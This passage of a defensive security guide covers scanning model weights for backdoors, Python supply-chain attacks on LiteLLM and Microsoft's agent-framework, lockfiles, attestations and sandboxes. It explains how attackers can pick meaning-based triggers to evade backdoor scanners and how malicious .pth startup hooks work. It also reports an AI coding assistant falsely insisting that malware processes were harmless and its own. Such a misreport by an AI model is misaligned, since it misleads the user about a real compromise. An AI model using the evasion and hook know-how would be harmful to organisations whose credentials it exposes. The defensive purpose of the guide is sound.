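Here the factor is 0.12 / 0.95, or about 0.13, so a clean result divides the odds by roughly eight. The false-alarm rate has little effect on this figure. The detection rate matters far more, and it is also the number that depends most on the attacker. The next table keeps false alarms at 5% and shows the probability of a backdoor after a clean result:

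| Probability before the test | Scanner catches 88% | Scanner catches 50% | Scanner catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.013% | 0.053% | 0.095% |
| 1% | 0.13% | 0.53% | 0.95% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 11.6% | 19.1% |

The 88% column is reasonable for an attacker who uses a fixed phrase and a fixed output. An attacker who has read about the scanner can choose a trigger based on meaning, or train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. The 10% column may then be more accurate, in which case a clean result is almost no evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour.

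A second scanner helps only if it catches backdoors that the first one misses. If both depend on leaked phrases, they will tend to fail on the same models, so the company can't divide the odds by eight a second time.

An alarm from a trigger scanner is easier to check than most because it comes with a candidate phrase. A developer can put the phrase before ordinary prompts and read the answers. One of Microsoft's 13 clean models nearly caused a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar, but a person reading them could probably have seen why.

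The company should run the scanner once on each new version of the weights and record the result in the inventory, along with the kinds of trigger the scanner covers. It should still choose the agent's tools and network access as if the model might have a backdoor.

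## Installing Python packages

A malicious Python package runs code with all the privileges of the user or process that starts it, and may do so before anyone has used the package. Malicious weights, by contrast, can harm the company only through what the agent does with their output.

### When a package can run code

Packages come in two forms. A wheel is a ready-built archive, which pip, Python's standard installer, unpacks into a folder called `site-packages`. A source distribution holds code that the installer has to build first, and to build it the installer runs the maintainers' own build script. Code in a package can therefore start at three moments:

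| Moment | What starts the code | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The installer builds a source distribution | Install wheels only |
| Import | A program imports the package, or the module that holds the code | Don't import it |
| Every Python start | Python reads a startup hook in `site-packages` | Don't install the package |

A startup hook is a file that Python processes each time it starts, whether or not the program imports the package. The usual kind has a name ending in `.pth`. Most lines in such a file name a folder where Python should look for packages, but Python executes any line that begins with `import`. A file with the following line would print "hello" at the start of every Python program, whatever the program did:

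`import sys; print("hello")`

According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the only way to switch this off is to start Python with the option `-S`. That option also stops Python from finding installed packages, so few applications can use it. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* explains that Python's developers have discussed removing the feature but have kept it because legitimate packages depend on it. Recent versions of Python do skip hidden `.pth` files.

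A hook runs only in the environment that contains it. If a developer keeps two projects in separate virtual environments, each with its own `site-packages`, a hook in one doesn't start when the other runs. But once the hook starts, its code can read any file the developer's account can read, including the other project's files.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub automation and stole an access token, according to Aqua Security (2026). Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some old ones still worked. On 19 March, the attackers used them to publish the malicious scanner and move its version tags.

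LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its automated tests. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's own account, names three weaknesses that allowed a compromised version of Trivy to lead to a compromised LiteLLM release. All the build steps shared one environment, long-lived publishing credentials were stored in it, and the scanning step did not pin Trivy to a fixed version. Boost Security counted more than 230 secrets that step could access, including the token for publishing on PyPI.

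Trivy is the most likely source of the token leak, but the evidence is circumstantial and nobody has published proof of the exact route. Boost Security read a sample of the scanning job's logs from 19 to 24 March, and every run in the sample had installed a clean version of Trivy. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) attributes the leak to a movable reference to Trivy's GitHub add-on, but Boost found that LiteLLM's GitHub workflows didn't use the add-on. A developer or another job may have downloaded the malicious version of Trivy directly.

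On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither version had a matching release on GitHub. In 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module, so it didn't affect developers who used only the client library. Version 1.82.8 kept that code and added a startup hook, `litellm_init.pth`. The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and API keys, encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that doesn't belong to LiteLLM.

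A bug in the hook revealed the attack. Each new Python process read the hook and started another. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces an engineer's conversation with an AI coding assistant after his laptop had accumulated about 11,000 processes. The assistant at first insisted that the processes were harmless and probably its own. The engineer's code editor had started a plug-in that depends on LiteLLM, and the installer had fetched the newest version without his asking, six minutes after its upload. His own project on the same laptop specified an older version and was not affected.

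PyPI puts the total exposure of the malicious LiteLLM releases at 2 hours 32 minutes, which means that it quarantined them at about 13:11. LiteLLM's notice says they were online for "about 40 minutes", and many later accounts repeat that figure. It can't be right, because FutureSearch downloaded the malicious file from PyPI at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload, and then reported it. PyPI also puts the first report at 79 minutes after the upload.

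The attackers also tried to hide the warning by using a maintainer's account to close the public report on GitHub at 12:49. Boost Security found that 293 of the report's 334 comments were empty phrases such as "Thanks, that helped!"

### Who installed the bad versions

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM gets roughly 1,700 downloads a minute in a normal week, so between 40% and 50% of installations were taking whatever version was newest. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports a lower figure, 46,996 downloads, but covers only the first 46 minutes because FutureSearch assumed PyPI had acted by then.

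Download counts are a poor estimate of the number of victims. One build server can download the same package hundreds of times a day, and 14,532 of the downloads FutureSearch counted were of version 1.82.7, whose malicious code did nothing without the proxy module. The count can also be too low, because a company's internal cache may download a file once and pass it to many machines.

Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because its build fixed the version of every dependency. So was anyone who installed from a lockfile, a file that fixes the exact version of each package, if the lockfile was older than the attack. FutureSearch also examined the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM:

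| Versions of LiteLLM that the package accepted | Packages | Bad versions allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 283 | Yes |
| Any above a minimum | 1,388 | Yes |
| Up to a maximum that was too high to help | 383 | Yes |
| Up to a maximum below 1.82 | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

Of these packages, 88% would have allowed the bad versions. Their developers may well have had lockfiles, but a lockfile protects only its owner's builds. Someone who installs the finished package gets whatever dependency versions its published requirements allow.

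Estimates of the damage remain rough. Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) noted on 1 April that the AI company Mercor was the first to confirm a breach. In August, eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) cited researchers who thought the attack might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. The number of pipelines is hard to reconcile with 119,000 downloads unless caches supplied many pipelines from a single download. The estimate also covers credentials that the malware could have reached, and the attackers may have obtained or used far fewer.

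### Later attacks

On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that both carried a startup hook and still installed Microsoft's genuine core package, so the toolkit worked normally. The hook in version 1.26.2 was a 23-byte file containing only `import af_runtime_diag`, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*.

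The malware copied stored credentials and read the environments of up to 300 other processes. It also requested new access tokens from Azure and the build service, though nobody has confirmed that it received any.

PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes. The attacker still had access and uploaded 1.26.2 two minutes later. PyPI removed that version after about eight minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's usual rate of 287 an hour. That matches the first 31 minutes only, and including the other eight gives about 190. But if half the users had pinned their version, as with LiteLLM, the true number would be under 100.

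None of the security firms' reports explain how the attacker got the right to publish. This was Microsoft's second such incident in six months. In the first, in May, an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of the company's durabletask package within 35 minutes, according to StepSecurity.

The other large campaign of 2026 is Mini Shai-Hulud, named after an earlier worm that spread through npm, the JavaScript package index. A wave in June, which researchers call Hades, reached PyPI. According to Averlon (2026), an attacker used a stolen, long-lived token to publish two malicious versions of pantheon-agents without changing its source code. Their startup hook downloaded Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and used it to run a credential stealer. OSV's *MAL-2026-5324* (2026) records the same method in pyphetools. More copies are likely, because the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) reported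 that somebody published the Shai-Hulud source code on GitHub in May and that modified versions were running within hours.

### What would have stopped them

The company can combine six measures. The table shows how each would have worked against these attacks:

| Measure | LiteLLM, March | agent-framework | Hades packages | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with digests | Stops it, if older than the attack | Same | Same | Updates become a deliberate task |
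| Internal mirror of approved versions | Stops it, unless someone approves the bad version | Same | Same | Someone has to run it and review updates |
| Waiting period of a day | Stops it | Stops it | Depends on how long they were online | Fixes arrive later |
| Wheels only | No effect | Probably none | No effect on the malicious wheels | Some packages have no wheel |
| Short-lived credentials | Stolen keys soon expire | Same, but the malware can request new ones | Stolen keys soon expire | Setup work for every service |
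| Restricted outbound traffic | Blocks the stolen data | Same | Fails if GitHub is allowed | The list of addresses needs upkeep |

### Lockfiles and mirrors

The company's inventory gives exact versions for its transitive packages but no digests. A lockfile should have both. This is a shortened entry for the last clean version of LiteLLM before the attack:

`litellm==1.82.6 --hash=sha256:164a3ef3e19f309e…`

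With the option `--require-hashes`, pip stops if any package, including a transitive dependency, has no listed digest or doesn't match the one listed. Tools such as `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` write files with these digests. PyPI warns that `pip freeze` is not a substitute, because it lists versions without digests.

A lockfile preserves whatever the developer received when it was made. If someone at the company had regenerated it at 11:00 UTC on 24 March, it would have recorded the malicious file's digest, and that file would have passed verification in every later installation. Older lockfiles would have kept installing the clean version. IT-Administrator writes that lockfiles wouldn't have protected users of agent-framework, but that is true only of lockfiles made during those 39 minutes.

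The digests matter even when the version is fixed, because one release can contain several files for different systems and Python versions. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing token could add a malicious file to a years-old release, and pip might have chosen it for anyone who had specified only the version. PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days, and its maintainers know of no case where this method was used.

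The change took effect when PyPI merged a patch on 8 July, although SecurityWeek reported that enforcement would come later. PyPI advises users not to rely on the rule yet, because it hasn't formally defined when a release is closed. Only 56 of the 15,000 most popular projects had added support for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old, so the rule should disrupt few maintainers. The rule doesn't stop a thief from publishing a new version, as happened in all the attacks above.

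A lockfile also covers only the installations that use it. The FutureSearch engineer's project was safe, but his editor's plug-in had its own dependencies. A company can close this gap by running an internal mirror, a server that offers only approved package versions, and blocking direct access to PyPI. Editors, build jobs and the agent's own scripts then all have to use the mirror. A mirror that automatically copies every new release doesn't provide this protection, and it may keep offering a malicious file after PyPI has removed it. If the sandbox can reach the mirror, the mirror also becomes part of the sandbox's boundary.

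### How long to wait before installing a new release

A waiting period makes the installer ignore files uploaded to PyPI too recently. In uv, a faster alternative to pip, the setting for one week is `exclude-newer = "P7D"`. PyPI announced an equivalent, `uploaded-prior-to = P7D`, for pip 26.1.

The next table compares the delay with how long malicious releases stayed online. The October figure is for a container image, which these settings don't cover, but it shows how fast people noticed.

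| Malicious release | Time online | Share of a one-day wait | Share of a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.2 | 8 minutes | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| LiteLLM, October | About 2 hours 30 minutes | 10% | 1.5% |
| LiteLLM, March | 2 hours 32 minutes | 11% | 1.5% |
| Telnyx, a telephone-services package, March | 3 hours 42 minutes | 15% | 2.2% |

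A one-day wait would have avoided all of these attacks with at least 20 hours to spare, so the other six days of a seven-day wait would have added nothing. But the table includes only attacks that somebody caught quickly. Trend Micro thinks the LiteLLM malware could have run unnoticed for days or weeks if it hadn't had a bug. A seven-day wait would help if discovery took three days, but not three weeks.

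Waiting before installing new releases also delays urgent fixes. If a package's maintainers release a fix on Monday morning and attackers start exploiting the flaw that afternoon, a company with a one-day wait stays vulnerable until Tuesday, and one with a seven-day wait until the following Monday. GitHub set a default wait of three days for Dependabot, its service for proposing updates, and exempted security fixes, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* (2026).

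The company should make the same exception, but only when a published advisory names the fixed version, since an attacker can also describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. In pip, `--uploaded-prior-to=P0D` cancels the wait for every package that a single command installs, so the developer should add `--no-deps` to keep pip from fetching brand-new dependencies.

Waiting also relies on other people to find the malware first. If everyone had waited, no laptop would have crashed on 24 March, and the LiteLLM attack might have lasted longer. Security firms would still find some malware, because they inspect new uploads without waiting for a victim. Three such firms caught the agent-framework releases, and reports from trusted researchers can trigger an automatic quarantine on PyPI. An attacker could still write malware that does nothing for its first eight days. A seven-day wait with an exception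 for security fixes is sensible for the company, because it rarely needs a new feature within a week.

### Builds, credentials and outbound traffic

The option `--only-binary :all:` makes pip refuse source distributions, so no build script can run during installation. This would have done little against the attacks of 2026, because a wheel can carry a startup hook just as easily. The option is still worth using because it removes one of the three routes of attack with almost no drawback. When the occasional package has no wheel, the company can build one on a machine that has no credentials and put it on its mirror.

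With PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature, the build service proves its identity for each release and receives a token that soon expires, so the publisher doesn't need to store a permanent one. FutureSearch claims that this would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. A token stolen days earlier would have been useless, but an intruder who controlled the release job could still have published a release.

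Eric Paulsen of the software firm Coder told Help Net Security that build credentials should expire within an hour. Expiry doesn't help much if malware can request new ones, as the agent-framework malware tried to do, so companies that install packages should also limit which jobs may request tokens and what those tokens allow. Some outside services accept only permanent keys, which companies have to keep off the machines that install packages.

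Restricting outbound traffic limits a machine to the addresses on an approved list. Neither `models.litellm.cloud` nor webhook.site, where the agent-framework malware sent its data, would normally be on that list. The Hades malware is harder to block because it downloaded Bun from GitHub and uploaded the stolen data to a GitHub repository. Many build machines need GitHub, and a rule that allows the whole site also allows the attacker's repository. The company can copy the source code it needs to an internal server and block GitHub for everything else, but that is considerably more work than maintaining a list.

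### Package names that models invent

Code-writing models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names, upload malware under it and wait for somebody to install the package. The risk is greater for an agent that installs packages by itself, because nobody sees the name first.

In the original large study, *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked every recommended package against the public indexes. The share of recommended packages that didn't exist averaged at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. The researchers found 205,474 different invented names.

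An attacker needs invented package names that a model repeats, so the team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten answers for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Anyone with access to a popular model can therefore find suitable names by asking it ordinary questions.

The models in the study are now old, and the rates for current ones may be much lower, particularly for agents that look up a package before installing it. But the lookup confirms only that the name exists, so it doesn't catch an invented name that an attacker has registered. A waiting period doesn't help either if the attacker registered the name months ago. The internal mirror blocks the installation because an invented name isn't on the approved list.

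### Recovering from a bad installation

If one of the company's machines has installed LiteLLM 1.82.8, using pip in the affected environment runs the malware again, because pip is a Python program and starting it makes Python read the hook. This happens both when uninstalling the package with pip and when checking for it with `pip show litellm`, as LiteLLM and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) both suggested. The FutureSearch engineer set off the malware a second time by reopening his editor.

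StepSecurity's advice after the agent-framework attack, which Help Net Security reports, is to isolate the machine before running Python or pip. A developer can then search for the hook with `find`, an ordinary system command that doesn't start Python:

`find / -name "litellm_init.pth"`

Going back to a clean version removes the hook but doesn't undo what the malware has already done. On Linux, the LiteLLM malware also installed a background service called "System Telemetry Service". Trend Micro found that this service contacted the attackers' server about every 50 minutes and could run any program they supplied, even after LiteLLM was removed. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the malware tried to install the same service on every machine in the cluster. According to IT-Administrator, the agent-framework malware left nothing similar behind, but its victims'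 credentials were just as exposed.

ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that Microsoft told affected developers to rebuild their environments completely and replace every credential. For the company, a safe order is:

1. Disconnect the machine, and keep a copy of its disk if anyone will investigate.
2. From a clean machine, revoke every credential that the affected one could reach.
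3. Cancel access tokens that services have already issued, since some stay valid after the key behind them changes.
4. Rebuild the machine from a clean image, with a lockfile from before the attack. Delete the bad version from package caches and the internal mirror, or the installer may fetch it again.
5. Issue new credentials, and search the logs for connections to the attackers' addresses and for unfamiliar logins.

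The company should finish the second and third steps before it starts the fifth. Aqua Security replaced its credentials over several days after the February theft, while some of the old ones still worked. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Aqua as saying that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets as they appeared. That would explain how the attacker published the malicious scanner on 19 March, nearly three weeks after Aqua announced the first theft.

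Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* therefore advises revoking all credentials at once before issuing any replacements. Everything that depends on the credentials stops working until they are replaced, which is probably why organisations prefer to replace them gradually. According to Boost Security, even Aqua's partial replacement seems to have made one scheduled job fail six times in a row. The company can shorten the outage by listing each machine's credentials in advance, and its inventory already has a column for them.

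## Checking where and how a package was built

A lockfile keeps the company using the file it first received, but it doesn't show where that file came from. LiteLLM reported that the March attackers seem to have bypassed its build system and uploaded their files directly to PyPI. A user who could see which system had built each file would have had a reason to reject those two releases. PyPI now provides this evidence through Trusted Publishing and signed attestations. LiteLLM had adopted Trusted Publishing by October, when attackers published malware through its build system.

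### Publishing without a stored token

With Trusted Publishing, PyPI accepts a short-lived identity from a named build workflow instead of a stored token. A workflow is a file of instructions that a build service, such as GitHub Actions, carries out. The procedure has four steps:

1. A maintainer registers the workflow on PyPI by entering the GitHub account, the repository and the workflow's file name. The maintainer can also name an environment, a GitHub setting that can make a job wait for someone's approval.
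2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity.
3. The workflow sends the statement to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the registered ones.
4. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that works only for that project and expires after 15 minutes.

A thief who finds the token in a log the next day can't use it. But registering a workflow doesn't cancel the project's older tokens, so the maintainers have to delete those themselves.

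PyPI checks the workflow's name and location but not its contents, so it doesn't detect changes to the instructions. It also doesn't check whether the person who started the workflow was authorized to do so.

### The fields of an attestation

PEP 740 is the Python standard for publishing attestations alongside packages, and PyPI has supported it since November 2024. PyPI's standard upload tool for GitHub creates an attestation by default when a project uses Trusted Publishing. The tool gets a Sigstore certificate that identifies the workflow, then signs the file's name and digest with a temporary key. PyPI rejects the upload if the signature is invalid, the digest doesn't match, or the certificate identifies a workflow the project hasn't registered.

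PyPI accepts two kinds of attestation. A publish attestation has an empty body and shows only that the workflow in the certificate published the file. A provenance attestation also describes the build. For an invented package called sheetkit, the company could make these comparisons:

| Field | Recorded value | What the company compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| File name | `sheetkit-2.4.0-py3-none-any.whl` | The file it downloaded |
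| SHA-256 digest | 9d41c7e2… | The digest it computes from its own copy |
| Repository | `sheetkit-dev/sheetkit` | The repository that the project's website links to |
| Workflow | `release.yml`, run for tag `v2.4.0` | The workflow behind earlier releases |
| Commit | 6be0f3a8… | The commit that the tag points to on GitHub |
| Builder | A machine run by GitHub | The build service the project normally uses |

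As with model signatures, the expected values have to come from an independent source, because an impostor's attestation can be valid too.

A command-line tool called `pypi-attestations` can check a file on PyPI against an expected repository:

`pypi-attestations verify pypi --repository <repository address> pypi:<file name>`

The company has to compare the workflow and commit separately. It should also confirm that the commit belongs to a branch or tag of the real project. GitHub stores a project and its forks (other people's copies) together, so a commit that exists only in a fork can appear under the original project's address.

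The repository field in GitHub's attestations identifies the repository whose workflow ran. That repository usually also contains the source code, but a workflow can download source code from any other repository, and the standard attestation doesn't have to record this.

### The SLSA levels

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation. It grades how well a build system protects its output and the record of how it made that output:

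| Build level | Requirement | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | The publisher supplies a record of the build | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build service runs the build and signs the record | Changing the package or its record after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own instructions | Forging a record from inside a build, or tampering with somebody else's build |

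GitHub rates its ordinary attestations at level 2. A project can reach level 3 by moving its build steps into a separate shared workflow that the calling project can't change.

Even level 3 doesn't require the record to list everything the build downloaded. Build levels also don't measure the quality of the source code. Version 1.2 of SLSA added separate levels for source code, and the highest requires two people to review each change.

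### LiteLLM's defences after March

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process within a week of the March attack. On 30 March, it announced that it had adopted Trusted Publishing and now ran security scans and tests in isolated environments. It had moved releases to a different repository from the one that checks new code, to make it harder for an attacker who got into the tests to reach the release credentials. It had also begun signing container images and blocked changes to Docker version tags after publication. It planned to add provenance attestations at a SLSA level but had not yet done so.

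IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that the release repository is private and that only one account, tied to a particular laptop in LiteLLM's office, could publish.

These were sensible responses to the March attack. The attackers had needed only a stolen PyPI token, but anyone repeating the attack would now have to take control of the release workflow.

### How the attackers reached the release workflow

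In its first updates in October, LiteLLM suggested that the attackers had exploited a recently patched flaw and found access tokens in the logs of an internal system. Many news reports still give that explanation, but *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) replaced it two days after the attack with LiteLLM's definitive account, which starts with a key that leaked in May.

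The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises that account. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an installation of LiteLLM's experimental platform for running AI agents. The team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that LiteLLM removed the file. Removing it would not have protected the key if someone had already copied the file.

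The agent platform needed access to GitHub so that its agents could propose code changes. LiteLLM had given it the personal token of one of the organisation's owners instead of a separate account with limited permissions. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and take this token, which gave owner-level access to every LiteLLM repository.

The attacker then added workflows that collected secrets from LiteLLM's build system, and obtained similar tokens for two engineers. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that required the office laptop for publishing. Any two engineers could then release a version together, with one starting the process and the other approving it. According to IT-Administrator, the change was temporary and was meant to let two engineers send customers bug fixes every day.

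On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off branch protection, the GitHub setting that stops people from overwriting a project's main line of code. The attacker then replaced the release workflow with an altered version that took its source code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a lookalike of the real `BerriAI/litellm` with an added hyphen. One stolen account started the release and a second approved it. Help Net Security reports that the attacker used a third account to delete the workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

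Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC, as seven wheels for macOS, Linux and Windows. It stayed there until 13:23 according to LiteLLM, or 13:20 according to the security firm Wiz. The malicious container images were available from 11:46 to 14:20 under four tags, including "latest" and "main-stable". LiteLLM's unchangeable version tags did not prevent this, because `v1.107.0` was new and the other three tags are meant to be reassigned to newer images.

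As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started. It looked for cloud credentials, SSH keys, browser logins and the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude. It also tried to read the database where LiteLLM's proxy stores users' keys for model providers. About four and a half hours later, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models they gave access to.

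Wiz put PyPI downloads of the malicious version at about 49,000, or roughly 480 a minute. The security firm Socket gives LiteLLM's normal rate as 23 million a week, or nearly 2,300 a minute. About one download in five was therefore malicious, compared with 40% to 50% in March. Both attacks took place around midday UTC on a weekday, so the difference may mean that more users had pinned their versions or set a waiting period, but download counts are too rough to confirm this.

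### Which checks the malicious release passed

Because the malicious version came from LiteLLM's own pipeline, as LiteLLM acknowledged again on 30 October, most of the usual evidence of authenticity was genuine. The next table works out how each check would have gone, based on the published accounts of the attack:

| Check | Expected | Version 1.107.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest of the download | The value PyPI lists | The same | Pass |
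| Workflow that uploaded to PyPI | LiteLLM's registered workflow | The same, with altered instructions | Pass |
| Signature on the container image | LiteLLM's key | The same | Pass |
| Matching version tag on GitHub | Present | Present, and free of malware | Pass |
| Source repository in the image's build record | `BerriAI/litellm` | `Berri-AI/litellm` | **Fail** |
| Startup files in the package | None in the source code | `cook.pth` and `sitecustomize.py` | **Fail** |

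In March, a user could have spotted the problem because the GitHub releases were missing. This time a clean tag existed, and someone who read the source code before upgrading would have found nothing wrong.

Checking the signature would not have exposed the malicious image either, because LiteLLM's own release process had signed it. The check would have passed even for a user who fetched the public key from a fixed commit, which LiteLLM had recommended as the strongest method.

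A rule requiring the source repository to be `BerriAI/litellm` would have caught the container image. Help Net Security reports that the image's build records gave the source as `Berri-AI/litellm`. A person could easily miss the hyphen, but a program that compares the names character by character would detect it.

The same rule would probably not have caught the PyPI package. If the wheels had PEP 740 attestations, the certificate would have named the private repository where LiteLLM's release workflow runs, which was the correct repository. If they had none, a rule requiring attestations would have blocked the malicious version, but also genuine releases that LiteLLM published the same way. Outsiders also can't open the private repository to see that the workflow changed that morning.

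The failed check on the image also depended on the method the attacker chose. Someone who controls the release workflow can download the genuine source code, add malware to the folder and build from there. The record may then show the right repository. The hyphen is good evidence that comparing source repositories is worthwhile, but the comparison may not catch the next attack.

The last check in the table needs no attestation. A wheel is an ordinary ZIP archive, so a developer can list its contents without installing it:

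`unzip -l <wheel file> | grep -E '\.pth|sitecustomize'`

At startup, Python processes `.pth` files and runs `sitecustomize.py` if it finds one. A few legitimate packages include startup files, but a new one in an existing package needs an explanation. Checking for new startup files would also have caught LiteLLM 1.82.8 in March, but not 1.82.7, which had none.

### When every field is right

An attestation can be accurate in every detail and still describe a malicious package.

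**The source code may be malicious.** The attacker in October had owner-level access to `BerriAI/litellm` and could have added the malware there. The build record would then have named the right repository and workflow, and a real commit. Putting malware in a public project is riskier because other developers may read the change before the release, which may be why this attacker used a lookalike. But a small change among hundreds of legitimate ones could easily escape notice.

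**The builder may be compromised.** In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, the package behind the YOLO image-recognition models. PyPI's analysis found that they had planted malicious files in a cache that the project's GitHub workflow used. The genuine workflow then built malicious packages from clean source code. SLSA's third level is meant to prevent this by forbidding one build from placing false entries in a cache that another build uses.

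The same attackers later uploaded two more malicious versions with an old PyPI token that the project hadn't revoked. Those versions had no attestations, so a user who required one would have rejected them. Attestations are quite good at exposing an upload that bypasses the build system, but much weaker when the attacker has compromised that system.

**The approver may not be the account holder.** Requiring a second person to approve each release protects against one dishonest engineer or one stolen account, but GitHub can establish only that two accounts took part. In October, the owner's stolen token gave an attacker access to both accounts, because the build system held secrets belonging to several people. The two approvals looked independent, but anyone with that token could obtain both.

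The rule that LiteLLM had relaxed was stronger in this respect, because an attacker who held only tokens would also have needed the laptop in the office. The old rule might not have stopped the release, since an owner can often change the rules, but changing them would have taken another step and might have alerted someone. A security key that a person has to touch for each approval offers similar protection without tying releases to one office.

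### What LiteLLM has changed since October

The most direct remedy is to revoke tokens. LiteLLM told users that it was revoking every token associated with its internal systems and outside suppliers, including tokens it had no particular reason to suspect. If it had revoked one key in May, this attack would not have been possible.

LiteLLM also replaced the key that signs its container images. According to LiteLLM, it made the change on 23 October, and by 30 October GitHub showed the commit with the new key as verified. LiteLLM then published the key's fingerprint. An attacker had held owner-level access to the same GitHub account two days before the change, so a careful user who saw the new key appear there on 23 October had good reason to wait for confirmation from another source.

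LiteLLM has signed its releases with short-lived identities instead of a stored key since 15 November, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. Each signature now identifies the workflow that made it. The change would not have stopped the October attack, because LiteLLM's real workflow made the signature in that attack.

Another change, a private registry, will temporarily prevent outsiders from comparing some LiteLLM packages with their source code. LiteLLM announced the registry on 27 October and says it opened on 12 November. Paying customers will get fixes for the most severe flaws there before LiteLLM publishes the source code, so that attackers can't study a fix before users have installed it. This is a reasonable trade-off, and the October attack did not affect LiteLLM's existing registry for enterprise customers. But until the source code is public, customers have to rely on LiteLLM's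 build system alone.

### How many packages have attestations

Most files on PyPI have no attestation. According to PyPI's review of 2025, 17% of that year's uploads included one, and more than 20% came through Trusted Publishing. The proportion of all PyPI files with an attestation is lower, because publishers didn't add attestations to their older releases.

Neither pip nor uv verifies attestations by default, so an ordinary `pip install` proceeds the same way whether a package has a valid attestation or none. PyPI does check each attestation on upload, so users who never look at one still get some benefit. But PyPI only checks that the project registered the workflow, which doesn't protect a user who installs the wrong project by mistake.

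The standard lockfile format, `pylock.toml`, already has an optional field for the identity of each package's publisher. An installer could compare that identity with the publisher of a proposed update and stop if they differ. So few packages have attestations that an installer requiring them would reject most of what people use.

### A policy for the company's mirror

The company can check attestations once, when a developer approves a new version for the internal mirror, so it doesn't need pip to support them. The inventory should list the expected repository and workflow for each direct package. Creating each entry takes a few minutes of reading, and a script can then compare later versions with it.

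1. **The last approved version had an attestation and the new one has none.** The company rejects the new version until the maintainers explain. A stolen token is one possible reason.
2. **The repository or workflow has changed.** A developer looks for an announcement somewhere other than the package's own page. Projects do move, but a difference of one character is a reason to stop.
3. **Everything matches.** The company still applies the waiting period and lists any new startup files.
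4. **The package has never had an attestation.** The company relies on the lockfile, the waiting period and a comparison of the package's files with the source code.

In the fourth case, a developer can compare most Python files with the tagged version on GitHub. Compiled files are harder to check, because the developer would have to rebuild them and get an identical result. LiteLLM now includes compiled Rust code, and it described the October malware as compiled too. The comparison would therefore have revealed the two startup files but might not have shown where the main program came from.

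For container images, the company should require both a valid signature and the expected source repository in the build record. Before relying on the sandbox to contain anything, it should also replace the "latest" tag on the sandbox's base image with the digest of an image it has checked.

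## Choosing a sandbox and checking it

A checked base image determines which files are present when a script starts. Other software has to keep the script from reading another client's spreadsheet or sending data out, and the company has to choose, configure and test that software.

### How each kind of sandbox works

The kernel handles every program's system calls and controls the whole machine, so a script that exploits a flaw in it may be able to read every file and switch off other protections. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a script can still reach.

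The lightest kind of sandbox is a set of rules that the kernel enforces on an ordinary process. On Linux, a feature called seccomp refuses system calls that aren't on an approved list, and another called Landlock limits which files a process can open. An operator usually needs both, because seccomp can't filter by file name and so can't allow access to one client's spreadsheet while blocking another's. Every approved call still runs the host kernel's code, including any flaws in it, and even a short Python script needs dozens of different calls. The kernel's developers warn in their documentation that filtering system calls isn't a sandbox by itself.

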